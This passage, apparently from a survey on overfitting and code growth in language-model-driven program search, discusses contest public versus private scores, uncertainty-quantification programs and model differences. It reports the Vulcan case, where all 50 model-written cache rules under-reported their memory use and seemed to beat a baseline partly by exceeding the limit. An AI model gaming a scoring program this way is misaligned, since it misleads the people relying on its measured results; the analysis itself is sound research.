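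The smallest dataset in the search had 192 training cases, just enough to avoid the problem. With 100 cases, ten blocks are empty, so Omni chooses a fifth of these parents by size alone. Zhang and colleagues found the error by reading the code. A repaired version gave better test scores on datasets with at most 100 training cases, but its formulas were slightly larger.

The error did not affect the score during the search, so it is not overfitting in the strict sense. It resembles tree code that is inactive on the training inputs but harmful on others.

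### Public and private scores

Programming contests allow a more direct test of overfitting, because their organisers score the final programs on private test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of search system and contest problem this way. The public and private scores both improved from the starting program to the final one in nine cases. In another nine, the public score rose but the private score fell. In the other 12, the private score did not change.

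| System | Cases | Both scores improved | Public up, private down |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Six of the nine losses were small, below 70 points on the contest's rating scale, including two of 1 and 3 points. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points in the private evaluation while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. On another, three of the four systems overfitted. In these data, the problem predicted overfitting better than the system did.

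Contest programs hardly grew in the typical run, so growth is unlikely to explain most of this overfitting. This fits the experiments with operator equalisation, which prevented bloat but not overfitting. But Pelleriti and colleagues did not separately report the lengths of the nine overfitted programs.

### Errors in the scoring program

Private test cases do not help if the scoring program is wrong. In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model wrote 50 rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small and fast store of data. Each rule had to report the memory it used for its own records, and all 50 reported too little. They appeared to beat a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%, but part of the gain came from exceeding the memory limit.

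Testing these rules on new data with the same scoring program would repeat the error. A size penalty would not reliably remove it either, because leaving out part of the memory count can make a program shorter. The scoring program has to measure memory itself, or someone has to inspect the code.

### When complex programs generalise well

*Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of complex programs doing well on unseen data. The evolved programs detect false claims by giving each claim an uncertainty score, which they compute from signals inside a small language model, such as the probability it assigns to each token. Seleznyov and colleagues measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, which is 50%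 for guessing.

The search ran 20 times with gpt-oss-120B and ten times with Claude models, usually for 500 rounds. It scored programs only on training data from PopQA, one of nine datasets of claims. The best evolved programs significantly beat the strongest hand-designed method on six of the nine and tied with it on one.

The prompt limited programs to three features. Programs from gpt-oss-120B kept to the limit, but those from the Claude models used 10 to 30 features and generalised better. The best Claude program was a weighted sum of 36 features. Seleznyov and colleagues also compared the number of lines in each program with its ROC-AUC on PopQA test data. Longer programs did consistently better only with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, scores clustered around 70% and 50% regardless of length. These differences are tentative because there were only ten runs across five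 Claude models, or about two per model.

The gains were also specific to the task. When Seleznyov and colleagues used the programs to decide which of a model's answers to reject, five Claude programs scored between 53.7 and 54.5, compared with 54.4 for the hand-designed method.

### Does prior knowledge prevent overfitting?

Seleznyov and colleagues were surprised that programs with so many features did not overfit. They conjecture that the language model's prior knowledge, combined with selection among separate programs, acts as a regulariser, meaning that it discourages fitting noise. A model that has learned what usually signals uncertainty may rarely propose a feature that works only by chance.

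They did not test this idea, and the amount of data may explain much of the result. The PopQA training data contain roughly 1,800 or more claims. By the least-squares formula used earlier, fitting 36 weights to 1,800 cases adds only 2% to the expected error. Searching over features adds more error, but there is still much less overfitting to prevent than with a few dozen cases.

Their comparison with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, also casts doubt on part of the conjecture. They kept the features of two Claude programs and refitted the weights to the PopQA training data. Across the other eight datasets, refitting lowered ROC-AUC by an average of about 0.8 points for one program and raised it by about 0.8 for the other. The evolved weights had no consistent advantage, so if prior knowledge helps, it probably helps through the choice of features.

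The bound that gives each program a weight in advance can make the idea precise. The weight could be the probability that the language model writes the program before it has any information about the data. If the model would write a particular yes-or-no classifier once in a million attempts, the margin for that classifier at 1,000 cases is 9.2 percentage points, however long the program is. The bound does not cover weights taken from an evolutionary search, because the search's prompts contain scores calculated from the data.

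*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* avoids this feedback. Its language model proposes programs from the training examples, and the method uses separate validation data only to choose among them. With 200 labelled examples in total, it often found the exact rule for tasks such as checking whether a number is prime. This shows that a model's prior knowledge can greatly reduce the data a search needs. But the labels had no noise, so the experiments do not show whether prior knowledge stops a search from fitting noise.

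### How much depends on the model

The effect of size control on code length is the most consistent of these findings, since it appeared with both GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, though both are small models from the same company. The relationship between complexity and performance is much less consistent. In the study by van Stein and colleagues, more deeply nested code did better on the test functions with GPT-4-Turbo but worse with GPT-4o.

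Models also differ in how much they vary the programs. Gurkan and colleagues repeated their experiment with seven model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in 300 steps, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. They ran each combination of model and prompt only once, but the differences are very large. A size control that reduces diversity could do more harm with a model that already produces few different programs.

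The prompt can matter as much as the model. With Gemini, a request for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures per chain, and a request for "a small mutation" led to fewer than two. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote edits, 20% of the code lines it changed were earlier lines with different numbers, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program. In tree-based GP, researchers can describe crossover exactly and calculate its effect on program size, but they have to measure a language model's effect again for each model and prompt.
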